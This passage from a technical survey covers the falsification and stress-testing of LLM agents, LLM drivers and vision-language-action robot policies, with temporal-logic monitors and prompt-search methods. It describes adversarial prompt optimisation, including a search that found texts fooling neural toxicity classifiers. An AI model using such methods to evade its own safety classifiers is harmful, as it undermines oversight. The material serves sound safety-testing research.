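Replacing "after" with "before" takes one word edit and reverses the order of the two calls, while turning the first instruction into the last takes seven and leaves the order unchanged. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes test inputs with syntactic variations, which change wording or format but keep the meaning, from those with semantic variations, which change the meaning.

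Another option is to measure distance by meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested how well the distance between embeddings predicts differences in performance. They embedded the system prompts from their searches for DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) and compared the accuracies of prompts at various distances. If close prompts perform alike, the differences in accuracy start small and grow with distance until they level off. On a task of labelling terms in financial text, the differences levelled off at about four times the distance found on the other two tasks, which were translating descriptions of financial formulas into code and AppWorld. In AppWorld, the task most similar to the payments agent's, an agent completes multi-step tasks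 in common apps.

A small step in meaning is therefore more useful on some tasks than on others. The results may also look smoother than those of a falsifier that runs each prompt once, because each accuracy is an average over dozens or hundreds of examples.

### Small edits with large effects

Even with a good measure of distance between inputs, a small change in the text may sharply change the model's performance. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.6, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". GPT-4o's average over all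 the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an extreme outlier. A search that had tried several other characters would have found little to indicate such a large drop.

All of those models date from 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as tool-using agents. They gave each task in its original wording and in five paraphrases, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Sensitivity to paraphrase still varied substantially between models, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. This sensitivity is more surprising because most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well.

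Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. This ratio can hide changes that matter to a falsifier. If rewording makes the agent fail one task it had passed and pass another it had failed, the ratio stays at 1.

The way a model produces text is part of the explanation. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and under *greedy decoding* it outputs the most probable one. A slight change in the prompt can make a different token the most probable, much as a slight change in position can switch a driving policy from braking to coasting, and the model then continues from different text. If the token is part of a tool's name, the agent may call transfer instead of verify, and everything after that call may differ too.

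### A score with two values

The third difficulty concerns the monitor, and it would remain even if small changes to a prompt caused only small changes in the agent's behavior. The predicates in the payments rule, NOT((NOT verify) U transfer), have no thresholds, so the monitor scores each one +1 at a step where it holds and −1 where it does not.

Consider the trace lookup, verify, transfer. The predicate transfer has the values −1, −1, +1, and NOT verify has the values +1, −1, +1. The until clause gives these candidate scores:

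- Step 1: transfer is −1 and there are no earlier steps, so the candidate is −1.
- Step 2: transfer is −1 and NOT verify was +1 before it, so the candidate is min(−1, +1) = −1.
- Step 3: transfer is +1, but NOT verify was +1 and then −1 before it, so the candidate is min(+1, +1, −1) = −1.

The largest candidate is −1, and the outer NOT turns it into +1. For the trace (lookup, transfer, verify), the candidate at step 2 is min(+1, +1) = +1. This is the largest candidate, and the outer NOT turns it into a final score of −1.

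Every trace scores either +1 or −1, however long the trace or the formula. The clauses start with only these two values, negation swaps them, and a minimum or maximum returns one of the numbers it receives. An agent that verifies the payee twice, one that stops after lookup, and one that was a single token away from an unverified transfer all score +1.

Different constants help a little. If transfer counts as ±5 and verify as ±1, a trace without a transfer scores 5 and a trace that transfers only after verification scores 1. The lower score steers the search toward prompts that lead to a transfer, but it doesn't measure how close each of those prompts came to causing an unverified transfer. Later sections cover richer scores for tool calls.

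The result is a plateau like the one for the gear rules, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with abrupt responses. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of landscape in search problems generally: rugged ones, where neighbouring inputs have poorly correlated scores, and neutral ones, where changing the input leaves the score unchanged. The payments agent can have both problems at once, because its calls may change erratically with the wording while nearly all the resulting traces score +1.

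### What the numerical score provided

It would be wrong to say that text has taken away a smooth score, because the minima and maxima in the classical score already gave it kinks. As a drive changes, the moment of highest speed can jump from second 8 to second 20, and at that point the score has no derivative. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) removes the kinks by replacing the minimum of m numbers a₁, …, aₘ with

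−(1/k) log(exp(−k a₁) + … + exp(−k aₘ)).

This approximation has a derivative everywhere and lies below the true minimum by at most log(m)/k. For a speed sampled every tenth of a second over 20 seconds, m is 201, and with k = 10 the error can reach 0.53. An error that large could make the near miss that scored about +0.4 look like a violation. A larger k reduces the error but makes the curve bend more sharply.

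The classical score is continuous in the predicates' margins. If no margin changes by more than 0.5 at any moment, the score changes by no more than 0.5. A small change in the input can still change the score a lot, since a slightly different throttle can trigger a gear shift and alter the rest of the drive. Numerical search relied only on nearby inputs usually giving similar scores, and derivative-free methods can tolerate kinks and occasional jumps.

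For the payments agent, continuity in the margins still holds but does not help, because a margin can only stay the same or change by 2. Smoothing the minima and maxima would not help either, because the predicates would still jump.

### Fixed edits and grammars

The simplest way to restore small steps is to restrict the prompts until the search can list every neighbour. The tester writes a template with slots for details such as the sender, the reason for the payment and its urgency. With six slots and five phrasings for each, the template generates 15,625 prompts, each with 24 neighbours that differ in one slot. A grammar extends this by letting a phrase contain further slots. If the agent is deterministic, running all 15,625 prompts determines whether any of them leads to a violation.

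This repair reduces coverage, because the search finds only failures that the tester's phrasings can cause. The five phrasings in a slot also have no order, so the repair makes steps countable but does not make them small. Dobslaw and colleagues found both kinds of variation in existing test software. Giskard applies predefined changes of wording and format, while Promptfoo and DeepEval use a separate language model to generate inputs with different meanings.

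### Gradients at the embeddings

Inside a language model, each token v has its own embedding e_v, and the network computes its probabilities from these embeddings by differentiable operations. A gradient can therefore estimate what would happen if another token took a given place in the prompt. Let s be a differentiable score, w the current token and g the gradient of s with respect to the embedding at that place. To first order,

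s(v) ≈ s(w) + (e_v − e_w) · g.

Only e_v · g depends on the candidate v, so one matrix multiplication ranks the whole vocabulary. The search then computes the exact score for a few top candidates, instead of running the model separately for each of 50,000 tokens.

The score has to be differentiable, but whether a model produces a certain output is not, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, replaced this yes-or-no condition with the log-probability of the output. If an output has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always produces it. For the payments agent, the log-probability of a transfer call would also show how close the agent came to making one, which the ±1 score does not.

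The estimate is a straight-line approximation that gets worse with distance, so it can be poor for replacement tokens far from the current one. Jones and colleagues averaged the gradients at several random tokens to get a better estimate overall. They tested this by searching for prompts that make GPT-2 (2019) produce a given three-token output. Among the outputs that at least one method could produce, averaging succeeded in 58% of attempts and a single gradient in 29%.

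All of this requires access to the model's weights, which many companies keep private. In an agent, the gradient also stops wherever the model calls a tool, because ordinary software computes the reply. The later steps of the trace depend on that reply.

### Continuous spaces and decoding

A search can also use a *continuous relaxation*, in which each position in the prompt holds a weighted mixture of tokens. The search adjusts the weights, then replaces each mixture with its highest-weighted token. The final prompt may have quite a different effect from the mixtures. In the GPT-2 test, a method of this type succeeded in 4% of attempts.

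Projecting onto real tokens more often reduces the mismatch. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) keeps a continuous version of the prompt but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Small updates can accumulate in the continuous version until a different token becomes the nearest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recovers hidden concepts from image generators without gradients. It varies candidates in the embedding space, where the objective is continuous, and projects each one onto real tokens just before scoring it.

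A search space can also be learned. In *BOReFT*, Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) keep a language model's weights fixed and train a small set of adjustments to its internal state. A list of 64 numbers, b, determines the adjustment, and the model decodes the adjusted state into text. Bayesian optimisation then searches over b as it would over throttle settings.

Under greedy decoding, many nearby values of b produce the same text, so the score is piecewise constant in b. If the model samples its text at random, the *expected* score varies continuously with b. This holds even for a ±1 score. If a share p of the texts decoded from b leads to a violation, the expected score is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. In practice, the search still faces a plateau, because each run returns only +1 or −1. If p is 0.001, it takes about a thousand runs on average to find the first violation.

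Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a poor result. The *search gap* is the difference between the best expected score in the learned space and the expected score at the point the search has reached. More searching can close it. The *representational gap* is the difference between the best score of any text and the best expected score in the space, so searching that space further cannot reduce it. They bound this gap by assuming that the scores of two texts differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings. The bound is very weak when the score is ±1. If two prompts have embeddings 0.05 apart and only one leads to a violation, L must be at least 2/0.05 = 40. Once the errors in covering and decoding the space add up to 0.05, the bound is at least 2, which is already the largest possible difference between two scores.

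The main test of BOReFT satisfied the assumption by design. The task was to guess a hidden word, and each guess was scored by the similarity between its embedding and the target's. With Llama 3.2 1B (September 2024) generating the guesses, BOReFT found words absent from its training data in 8 of 15 runs of 500 guesses, while the best competing method found them in 3. On a second task, designing molecules, BOReFT had the best average result on one of three objectives but was well behind the best method on another. The words were about two tokens long and the training molecules about 31 tokens, and neither task involved instructions to an agent.

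Decoding also introduces failures. *LatentPrompt* (2025) decodes prompts from points between known prompts and notes that the raw text may depart from the expected format, for example by losing the placeholder for the user's input.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can propose the next prompt by reading the current one, its score and perhaps a summary of what went wrong, then writing a new version. The candidates are usually fluent, and the tester needs no access to the weights of the system under test. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1 in three ways. The best raised accuracy by 7 to 19 percentage points depending on the task, and the three finished within two points of one another on each task. But their procedure adopts a new prompt only if it scores strictly better than the current one. With a ±1 score, the search would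 stay at its starting prompt until a rewrite happened to cause a violation.

It is also unclear how much a rewriting model uses its feedback. Some methods call this feedback a "textual gradient" because it is supposed to show which way to change the prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) by putting wrong answers into the training data. A real gradient computed from wrong answers should mislead the search. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three datasets, although their tests could have missed small losses. They think the rewriting mostly improves general things like the answer format or an instruction to reason step by step, and rarely draws on a particular question. This is a concern for falsification, because the search needs to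 learn from the particular trace in which the agent almost made a mistake.

Rewriting may also keep producing variations on the same few prompts. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a language model rewrite short programs repeatedly. In 87% of the chains of rewrites, more than 93% of the rewrites had a structure that had already appeared. Random changes to the same programs kept producing new structures, so there were still new ones to find. This result may not carry over to prompts, but a falsifier that relies on rewriting should at least count how many distinct prompts it has tried.

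### Which prompts count

For the transmission, a range for each pedal was enough to define the permitted inputs. Text needs a comparable limit, so the task is to minimise the score over an admissible set of prompts. A counterexample is evidence only about inputs of that type.

One reason for a limit is gibberish. Jones and colleagues report that an unconstrained search often returned unnatural or meaningless prompts. Such a prompt shows that the model can fail, but no customer would write it, and repairing that failure may do nothing for the messages the agent really receives. They added a term to the score that rewards prompts to which a language model assigns a high probability:

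(1/(m − 1)) (log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)),

where x₁, …, xₘ are the tokens of the prompt. They also fixed the opening words. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) builds the preference into the search itself. It extends prompts one token at a time and keeps the continuations that score best on a measure that includes their probability under a language model.

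Requiring prompts to be fluent does not exclude those that ask for the violation, such as "Pay the invoice before you verify the account." How to interpret the resulting violation depends on who is speaking and what the rule is for. If the speaker is a customer and the rule is supposed to hold whatever customers say, the prompt is a fair test and the violation is serious. If the speaker is a manager who is entitled to waive the check, the agent has followed a legitimate order and the formula lacks an exception. If the tester wants to know whether the agent forgets verification during routine work, the prompt doesn't test that. Jones and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem when they searched for prompts that lead to a chosen output. They required the prompt and output to share no tokens, because the search could otherwise succeed by having the model copy or repeat text.

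A ban on shared tokens is easy to check, but a rule such as "The message must not ask the agent to skip verification" requires a judgement about meaning, and a tester may want a trained classifier to make it. The search can then exploit the classifier's mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used neural networks to judge toxicity, their optimiser returned texts that fooled the networks and did not show the intended behaviour. They switched to a cruder measure that sums a separate value for each token. A falsifier for the payments agent could fail in the same way, by finding a message that plainly asks for an unverified transfer but that the classifier does not flag.

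## A language-model driver tested with altered prompts

In *Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed set of template edits to the prompts of language models that drive a car in a highway simulator. At each step the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, decelerate, or idle (keep the current lane and speed).

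### The driver and its prompt

The description gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the model's car and of the five nearest vehicles. In one scene, the car travels at 24.78 m/s, 9.70 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 19.48 m/s in the same lane. The prompt also contains three worked examples from similar scenes and a line about driving style. The conservative line is "Drive safely and avoid collisions", while the aggressive one also includes an instruction to drive fast when it is safe. For this scene, Llama 3.2 3B's output first described the distance as safe, then as below the preferred 30 metres, and ended with a decision to decelerate.

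Chakraborty and colleagues used four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B (September 2024), Dolphin 3.0 8B (January 2025), DeepSeek-R1 14B (January 2025) and Qwen 3 8B (April 2025). They turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode. They sampled the models' answers partly at random, so the same prompt could lead to different actions.

The first experiments measured how often the chosen action changed when prompts were altered by hand. DeepSeek was more consistent than Llama, and merely shuffling the order of the details had a large effect. The automated tests excluded DeepSeek because it could take more than five minutes per decision.

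### An adversary that edits the prompt

*Adaptive stress testing* treats the search for failures as a Markov decision process, a reinforcement-learning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent is an adversary whose reward grows as the tested system behaves worse, as with CRLFal's attacker on the car transmission.

The framework comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) looks for the most likely path to a failure, and was tested on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Chakraborty and colleagues leave out likelihood, so they treat the loss of a sensor that rarely fails the same as the loss of one that often does.

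In their version, the state is a list of prompt settings, and the adversary has nine actions:

- set the driving style to conservative, or set it to aggressive (two actions);
- remove all positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details (four actions);
- remove the worked examples;
- add random noise to the numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.2;
- shuffle the order of the vehicles and their details.

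Style, examples, noise and order have two options each, which gives 16 combinations. At least one of the four kinds of sensor data must remain, which allows 15 combinations of data, so there are 16 × 15 = 240 settings. The adversary can reach most of them through several different sequences of edits. The paper counts 17,320 sequences, but 12,232 remain after excluding those that remove all four kinds of data.

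Testing all 240 settings in 20 scenes, with five answers per setting, takes 24,000 model calls. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that this would cost $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices, and they give this cost as the reason for a guided search. But $95 is a modest sum for a safety test, so larger sets of edits and more expensive agents are stronger reasons to use one.

### One round of tree search

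The adversary chooses its edits by Monte Carlo tree search, which ForeSee used on parts of a formula. Each node of the tree is a prompt setting, and each branch is an edit. A round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node s it takes the edit a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s,a)), as *GLIDE* (2026) sets out. Q(s,a) is the average reward that followed the edit so far, N(s) counts visits to the node, N(s,a) counts uses of the edit, and c sets the weight given to exploration.
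2. **Expansion.** The search tries a new edit and adds the resulting setting to the tree. The driver answers five prompts generated under this setting, and the search stores the five actions.
3. **Simulation.** The search continues with further edits, up to a depth limit, to estimate what can follow from the new setting.
4. **Backpropagation.** The search updates the counts and averages of every edit on the path.

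Suppose the search has visited a node ten times. It removed the examples eight times, with an average reward of 0.5, and added noise twice, with an average reward of 0.2. With c = 1, the values are 0.5 + √(2.30/8) = 1.04 for removing the examples and 0.2 + √(2.30/2) = 1.27 for adding noise. The search adds noise next, because two attempts are too few to rule it out.

The reward for an edit is the change in a measure of undesirability, U:

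r = U(new setting) − U(old setting).

U counts as zero at the start, so the rewards along a path add up to the value of U at its last setting. Removing position and then speed leads to the same setting as removing them in the reverse order, and the search reuses the stored actions when it reaches that setting again by the other order.

### Three measures of undesirability

Let N be the number of sampled answers, here five, and Cₐ the number of answers that chose action a. Two of the measures treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. The first is the *Shannon entropy*, −Σ (Cₐ/N) log(Cₐ/N). The second, which Chakraborty and colleagues call *action diversity*, is the product of (1 − Cₐ/N) over all the actions. They scale both to run from 0 to 1. With five available actions, the possible splits give these values:

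| How the five answers divide | Entropy | Action diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures rank the splits in the same order, but diversity rises faster at the first disagreement. Neither depends on what the actions do, so five answers that all steer into another car score 0, while a split between braking and moving to an empty lane scores well above 0 even if both are safe.

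The third measure is the negative of the average reward that the simulator gives for the five actions. The simulator rewards speed and penalises collisions, so this measure does register a crash. It also counts slow driving as undesirable, so a setting that makes the model brake sensibly can score badly. Unlike the first two measures, it requires access to the simulator's reward function.

### How much the guidance helped

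For each model, Chakraborty and colleagues picked 20 dissimilar scenes from that model's own drives and built a tree of each type for every scene. The "whole" trees used 1,000 rounds and covered nearly all the settings. The "deep" and "shallow" trees each visited about 60 settings. Deep trees used 64 rounds and allowed up to seven edits in a row, while shallow trees used 100 rounds and allowed up to five. The table shows the average share of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions, with entropy as the objective.

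| Model | Whole | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Qwen was far more consistent than the other two models. Newer and larger models may be more consistent still, which would make settings that cause disagreement rarer and harder to find by search.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the lower-compute trees search efficiently, since they give much the same picture of each model with a quarter of the computation. That conclusion is fair for a survey of the model's behaviour, but a random quarter of the settings would also give much the same picture. A search that was good at finding disagreement should visit a clearly higher share of settings with disagreement than the whole tree contains, and none of the lower-compute trees did so consistently. With 64 rounds for about 60 settings,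 a search of a deep tree probably uses most of its rounds to find out what the edits do and has few left to act on the results.

In 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues published a revised version, *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, with a more direct test. They compare the tree search with two random searches on Qwen, using about 120 settings per scene. One random search draws settings without repeats, and the other builds a tree but picks every edit at random. These are the right controls because they separate the benefit of guidance from the benefit of trying many settings.

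Other work suggests that Monte Carlo tree search may not be the best choice. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than Monte Carlo tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) looks for changes to questions that make a model answer incorrectly, using a simpler tree search that always expands the most promising node.

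The edits may also be hard to learn from. In one scene with Llama, under the conservative style and without examples, action diversity was 0.87. Shuffling the details lowered it to 0, and then removing the lane details raised it to 0.94. Settings one edit apart can therefore have almost opposite scores, and an edit's effect depends on the edits before it. Some of these jumps may be due to chance. An action with a probability of 0.7 has about a one in six chance of coming up five times out of five, and because the search stores the answers, it never corrects such a result.

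How much Qwen's actions varied also depended on the scene. In one scene, another car merged close by, and Qwen switched between merging left and decelerating; 33 settings produced three or more different actions. Removing positions or speeds tended to increase disagreement among the actions, while adding noise tended to reduce it. In another scene, Qwen was in the right-most lane with a vehicle ahead to the left, and it decelerated under every setting.

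### From single decisions to whole drives

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the trees on new drives. At each step they found the stored scene whose description was most similar to that of the current scene, and applied its highest- or lowest-entropy setting. Over about 55 steps from five drives, the choice of setting affected how much the answers varied, most clearly for Qwen.

Chakraborty and colleagues also let Qwen drive ten times under these settings, so that each action determined the next scene. With the entropy trees, reward did not clearly differ between the high- and low-entropy settings. With the reward trees, the settings that had looked best led to high rewards from step to step but also to crashes at high speed. The settings that had looked worst did not reliably cause crashes. They attribute this last result to having only 20 stored scenes. The objective is probably also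 part of the problem, because a reward for one step favours acceleration and does not reflect a collision several steps later.

Two smaller tests used Qwen with shallow trees. In the first, Qwen steered a robot through a crowd of 20 simulated people by choosing its velocity. Velocities are continuous, so the objective was the average distance between Qwen's five proposed velocities. In the example scene, several prompt edits led to velocities that pointed away from the goal or towards other people, or that exceeded the robot's speed limit. In the second test, Qwen had to land a spacecraft on the moon in random gusts by firing one of three thrusters or none. The objective was negative reward. Removing the position data consistently led to poor results, unsurprisingly, since Qwen needs it to aim for the landing site. Each test shows that the method runs in a new setting, but one example scene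 is too little to establish how well it works there.

### The missing formula

This study uses the same loop as falsification but has no rule about behaviour over time. The simulator stays frozen at a single step while the adversary edits the prompt, so there is no trace on which to evaluate a temporal formula. The loop produces a prompt setting under which the model's next decision is inconsistent or earns little reward. This is not a counterexample, because the model has not broken any stated requirement.

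The edits also mix tests of whether the model responds consistently to the same information, such as shuffling the details, with tests of how it performs with less information, such as removing the speeds. If the rule says that a car must keep its distance, a violation after a shuffle is stronger evidence against the driver than one after the loss of all position data. Chakraborty and colleagues defend removing information because real sensors fail and different vehicles carry different sensors, and their revised version separates the two kinds of edit. *ICR-Drive* (2026) keeps the environment fixed and varies only the wording of the driving instructions.

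### A distance rule for the whole drive

The search works with any measure of undesirability, so a robustness score could replace the three measures above. The construction below illustrates this, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not test it.

Let *gap* be the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane, with a cap of 100 if the lane is clear. The monitor has to read it from the simulator, because the prompt may contain noisy positions or none. The five test drives had about 55 steps in total, or 11 decisions per drive. With one decision per second, a simple rule for a drive is

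G[0,11](gap ≥ 6).

Its score is the smallest gap during the drive minus 6. A threshold of 30 metres, the preferred distance in Llama's answer, would not work here because the example scene starts with a gap of 9.70 metres, and the car would break the rule before the model made its first decision. The preferred distance fits better in a rule about recovery, such as G[0,11](gap < 30 → F[0,10] gap ≥ 30), which gives the driver ten seconds to restore it. That rule needs a longer simulation because its last window ends at second 21.

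In the example scene, the car closes on the vehicle ahead at 24.78 − 19.48 = 5.30 m/s. Suppose the vehicle ahead holds its speed. If the model brakes at once, at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 9.70 − 5.30²/(2 × 4) = 6.19 m before it starts to grow. If the gap never gets smaller than that later in the drive, the score is +0.19, a near miss. If the model idles for the first second instead, the gap falls to 4.40 m and the score is at most −1.60, whatever the model does next. Five answers of "idle" would score 0 for both entropy and diversity, but under the rule each leads to a counterexample.

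The adversary would now choose a setting, keep it for a whole drive, and use the negative of the robustness score as U. Since the driver's answers are partly random, the search could run five drives per setting and keep the lowest score. That score doesn't measure how often a setting leads to a violation, which would take repeated sampling to estimate. Using the robustness score solves the third difficulty with text, that the score has only two values, because the gap is a number even though the prompt is not. The edits would still be discrete, and a small edit could still change the drive completely. The score could also jump when a vehicle merges into the lane, and the tester would have to decide whether the driver is to blame for that.

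The price is more model calls. Testing every setting in 20 scenes would take

20 scenes × 240 settings × 5 drives × 11 decisions = 264,000 calls,

which is 11 times as many as before, or about $1,050 at the same price per call. Visiting only 60 settings per scene would reduce this to 66,000 calls and about $260. Under the first rule, a drive can stop as soon as the gap falls below 6 metres, which saves some calls. It would be cheaper still to use the frozen scenes to pick out promising settings and simulate whole drives only for those, but Qwen's ten drives suggest that single decisions are a poor guide to crashes.

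A tester who allows only edits that leave the traffic data intact can vary the driving style, the examples and the order, for a total of eight settings. Testing all of them in 20 scenes takes 8,800 calls, so a guided search is unnecessary. It becomes necessary if the adversary can choose a new setting before every decision, as when disturbances vary during a flight. Eight settings and 11 decisions allow 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, sequences for each scene.

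## Robot policies that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", to motor commands. Like the language-model driver, it takes text as input and produces numeric motion, but it outputs continuous movements of an arm and a gripper instead of choosing from five actions. The trace therefore contains positions, speeds and distances at every moment, and a monitor can measure by how many centimetres the arm missed a glass.

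Like the distance rule for the car, this solves the problem of the two-valued score. But instructions still can't be varied continuously, and a small edit can still have a large effect.

### Training by imitation

Nearly all of the policies discussed below learned by imitation. Their developers recorded successful demonstrations, often produced by people steering the robot remotely, and trained a network to reproduce the recorded action for each image and instruction. Shi and colleagues instead tested controllers trained with reinforcement learning.

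Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign* that a weakness of imitation is that the data show what the expert did but not which actions would have been wrong for the same instruction. They trained their policy by offline reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards to recorded data and needs no new attempts. It is the only policy here trained this way, and its results are relevant to whether policies follow their instructions at all.

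### Ten rules for handling objects

Tests of robot arms usually check only whether the task was complete at the end. A robot that puts a bowl in a cupboard after hitting the door with it counts as successful. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, check the whole movement against LTLf formulas. They wrote ten templates in eight categories, given here in slightly simplified form ("next" means at the following step):

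| Category | Templates |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | G NOT(collision OR bad contact) |
| Grasp stability | G(grasped → (stable grasp U released)) |
| Release stability | G(released → F settled) |
| Cross-contamination | G(contaminated → (NOT clean contact U sanitised)) |
| Action onset | G(skill begins → preconditions hold) |
| Mechanisms | G(door or drawer hits something → F(retracts AND F recovered)) |
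| Containment | G(transfer → F contained) |
| Enclosures and access | G(item inside → next(NOT insert another U cleared)) |
| | G(reach in → fully open) |
| | G(placing inside begins → (NOT released U object inside)) |

A program computes the predicates from the simulator's internal state, which the policy does not receive as input. The program reads all contacts, positions, speeds and joint angles every 50 milliseconds. An object counts as grasped if at least two parts of the gripper's fingers touch it and the fingers have closed far enough. It counts as settled if something suitable supports it, it moves at less than 5 cm per second relative to that support, and the gripper is more than 1 cm away. Some predicates also depend on the kind of object. A catalogue of 262 kinds of object and fixture lists properties such as "raw" and "fragile", so one rule about raw food covers every kind of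 raw food in the catalogue.

### The stable-grasp rule as an automaton

To check a formula during a run, the software translates it into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a fixed set of states with exactly one next state for each combination of predicates. The monitor has to remember only the current state. The run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run ends. The automaton for G(grasped → (stable grasp U released)) has three states:

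- **Waiting** (accepting). The robot holds nothing, or has just released something. A stable grasp leads to Holding.
- **Holding** (not accepting). The automaton stays here while the grasp is stable, and a release leads back to Waiting. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the next state is Violated.
- **Violated** (not accepting). Every combination of predicates leads back to this state.

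If the recording stops while the robot is holding a cup securely, the automaton is in the Holding state and the run counts as a violation, because the ordinary "until" operator requires an eventual release. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced it with "weak until" in the version they ran. After many such repairs, the ten templates became 20 more detailed formulas. For example, contact readings can drop out for a single frame, so "grasped" changes value only after five consecutive frames agree. A companion formula checks that the robot meant to let go, because otherwise an object that slips out of the gripper could be counted as released.

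The Violated state has no exit, which is correct for the formula, since a good grasp later in the run cannot undo an earlier slip. It also suits a falsifier, which needs only one violation. But someone who wants to measure how safely a policy works also needs to know whether the robot recovered, how long that took and whether it slipped again. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each formula with a recovery condition. For this rule, the condition is that the object moves together with the gripper again or is no longer in its grasp. When the condition holds, the monitor returns to Waiting. An invented run with two slips shows the difference:

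| Step | Event | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper empty | Waiting | Waiting |
| 2 | Stable grasp | Holding | Holding |
| 3 | Object slips | Violated | Violated (first time) |
| 4 | Grasp stable again | Violated | Waiting |
| 5 | Grasp still stable | Violated | Holding |
| 6 | Object slips | Violated | Violated (second time) |
| 7 | Release | Violated | Waiting |

Raw counts of violations would favour policies that do little. Suppose one policy grasps 100 objects and slips five times, while another grasps ten and slips twice. The second policy has fewer slips but slips more often per grasp. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the number of violations, V, by the number of *triggered events*, N, both counted over all runs. An event is triggered when the condition before the arrow becomes true and the robot then either fulfils the rest of the rule or breaks it. In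 the example, V/N is 0.05 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. The ratio can exceed one because a robot can break the same obligation repeatedly.

### Violations in successful runs

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies: OpenVLA (June 2024), π0 (October 2024), π0.5 (April 2025), GR00T N1.5 and N1.6 (both 2025), Cosmos Policy (January 2026) and RLDX-1 (May 2026). All seven ran on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and five also ran on the 50 kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365. The researchers ran each policy 50 times on each task, using a version that its developers or others had already adapted to the benchmark with demonstrations.

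Each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs on RoboCasa365 and in 3% to 27% on LIBERO. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, but every policy also broke rules in successful runs, at rates of 0.007 to 0.041 violations per triggered event. For tasks that involve plating and serving food, the rate was higher in successful runs (about 0.10) than in all runs together (about 0.06). In these tasks the robot may often reach its goal through unsafe contact, and a test of only the final state would miss these violations.

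Whether better policies were also safer depended on the benchmark. On LIBERO, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the same correlation was +0.66, but it rests on five policies and is not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. A more cautious conclusion is that success did not predict safety on RoboCasa365.

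A comparison of three training recipes for GR00T N1.5 is better evidence because all three used the same network. The success rate rose from 17.8% with the weakest recipe to 54.7% with the strongest, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. More and better-matched demonstrations taught the policy to finish tasks but not to avoid violations. The types of violation did change. The policy's grasps became more stable, but it more often failed to get objects into the right container.

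These results depend on the monitor being right. It flagged 0.73% of the rule checks on human demonstrations in RoboCasa365, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A person reviewed all 81 violations reported in the demonstrations from both benchmarks and agreed with each one. The review covered only 19 checks that the monitor had passed, so it provides much less evidence about missed violations. The contamination results also partly reflect the benchmark. The simulator has no cleaning action, so "sanitised" is never true, and in many tasks the food starts raw and already touching the plates. Huang and colleagues treat contamination violations as a property of the tasks rather than a fault of the policies.

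### Searching for difficult instructions

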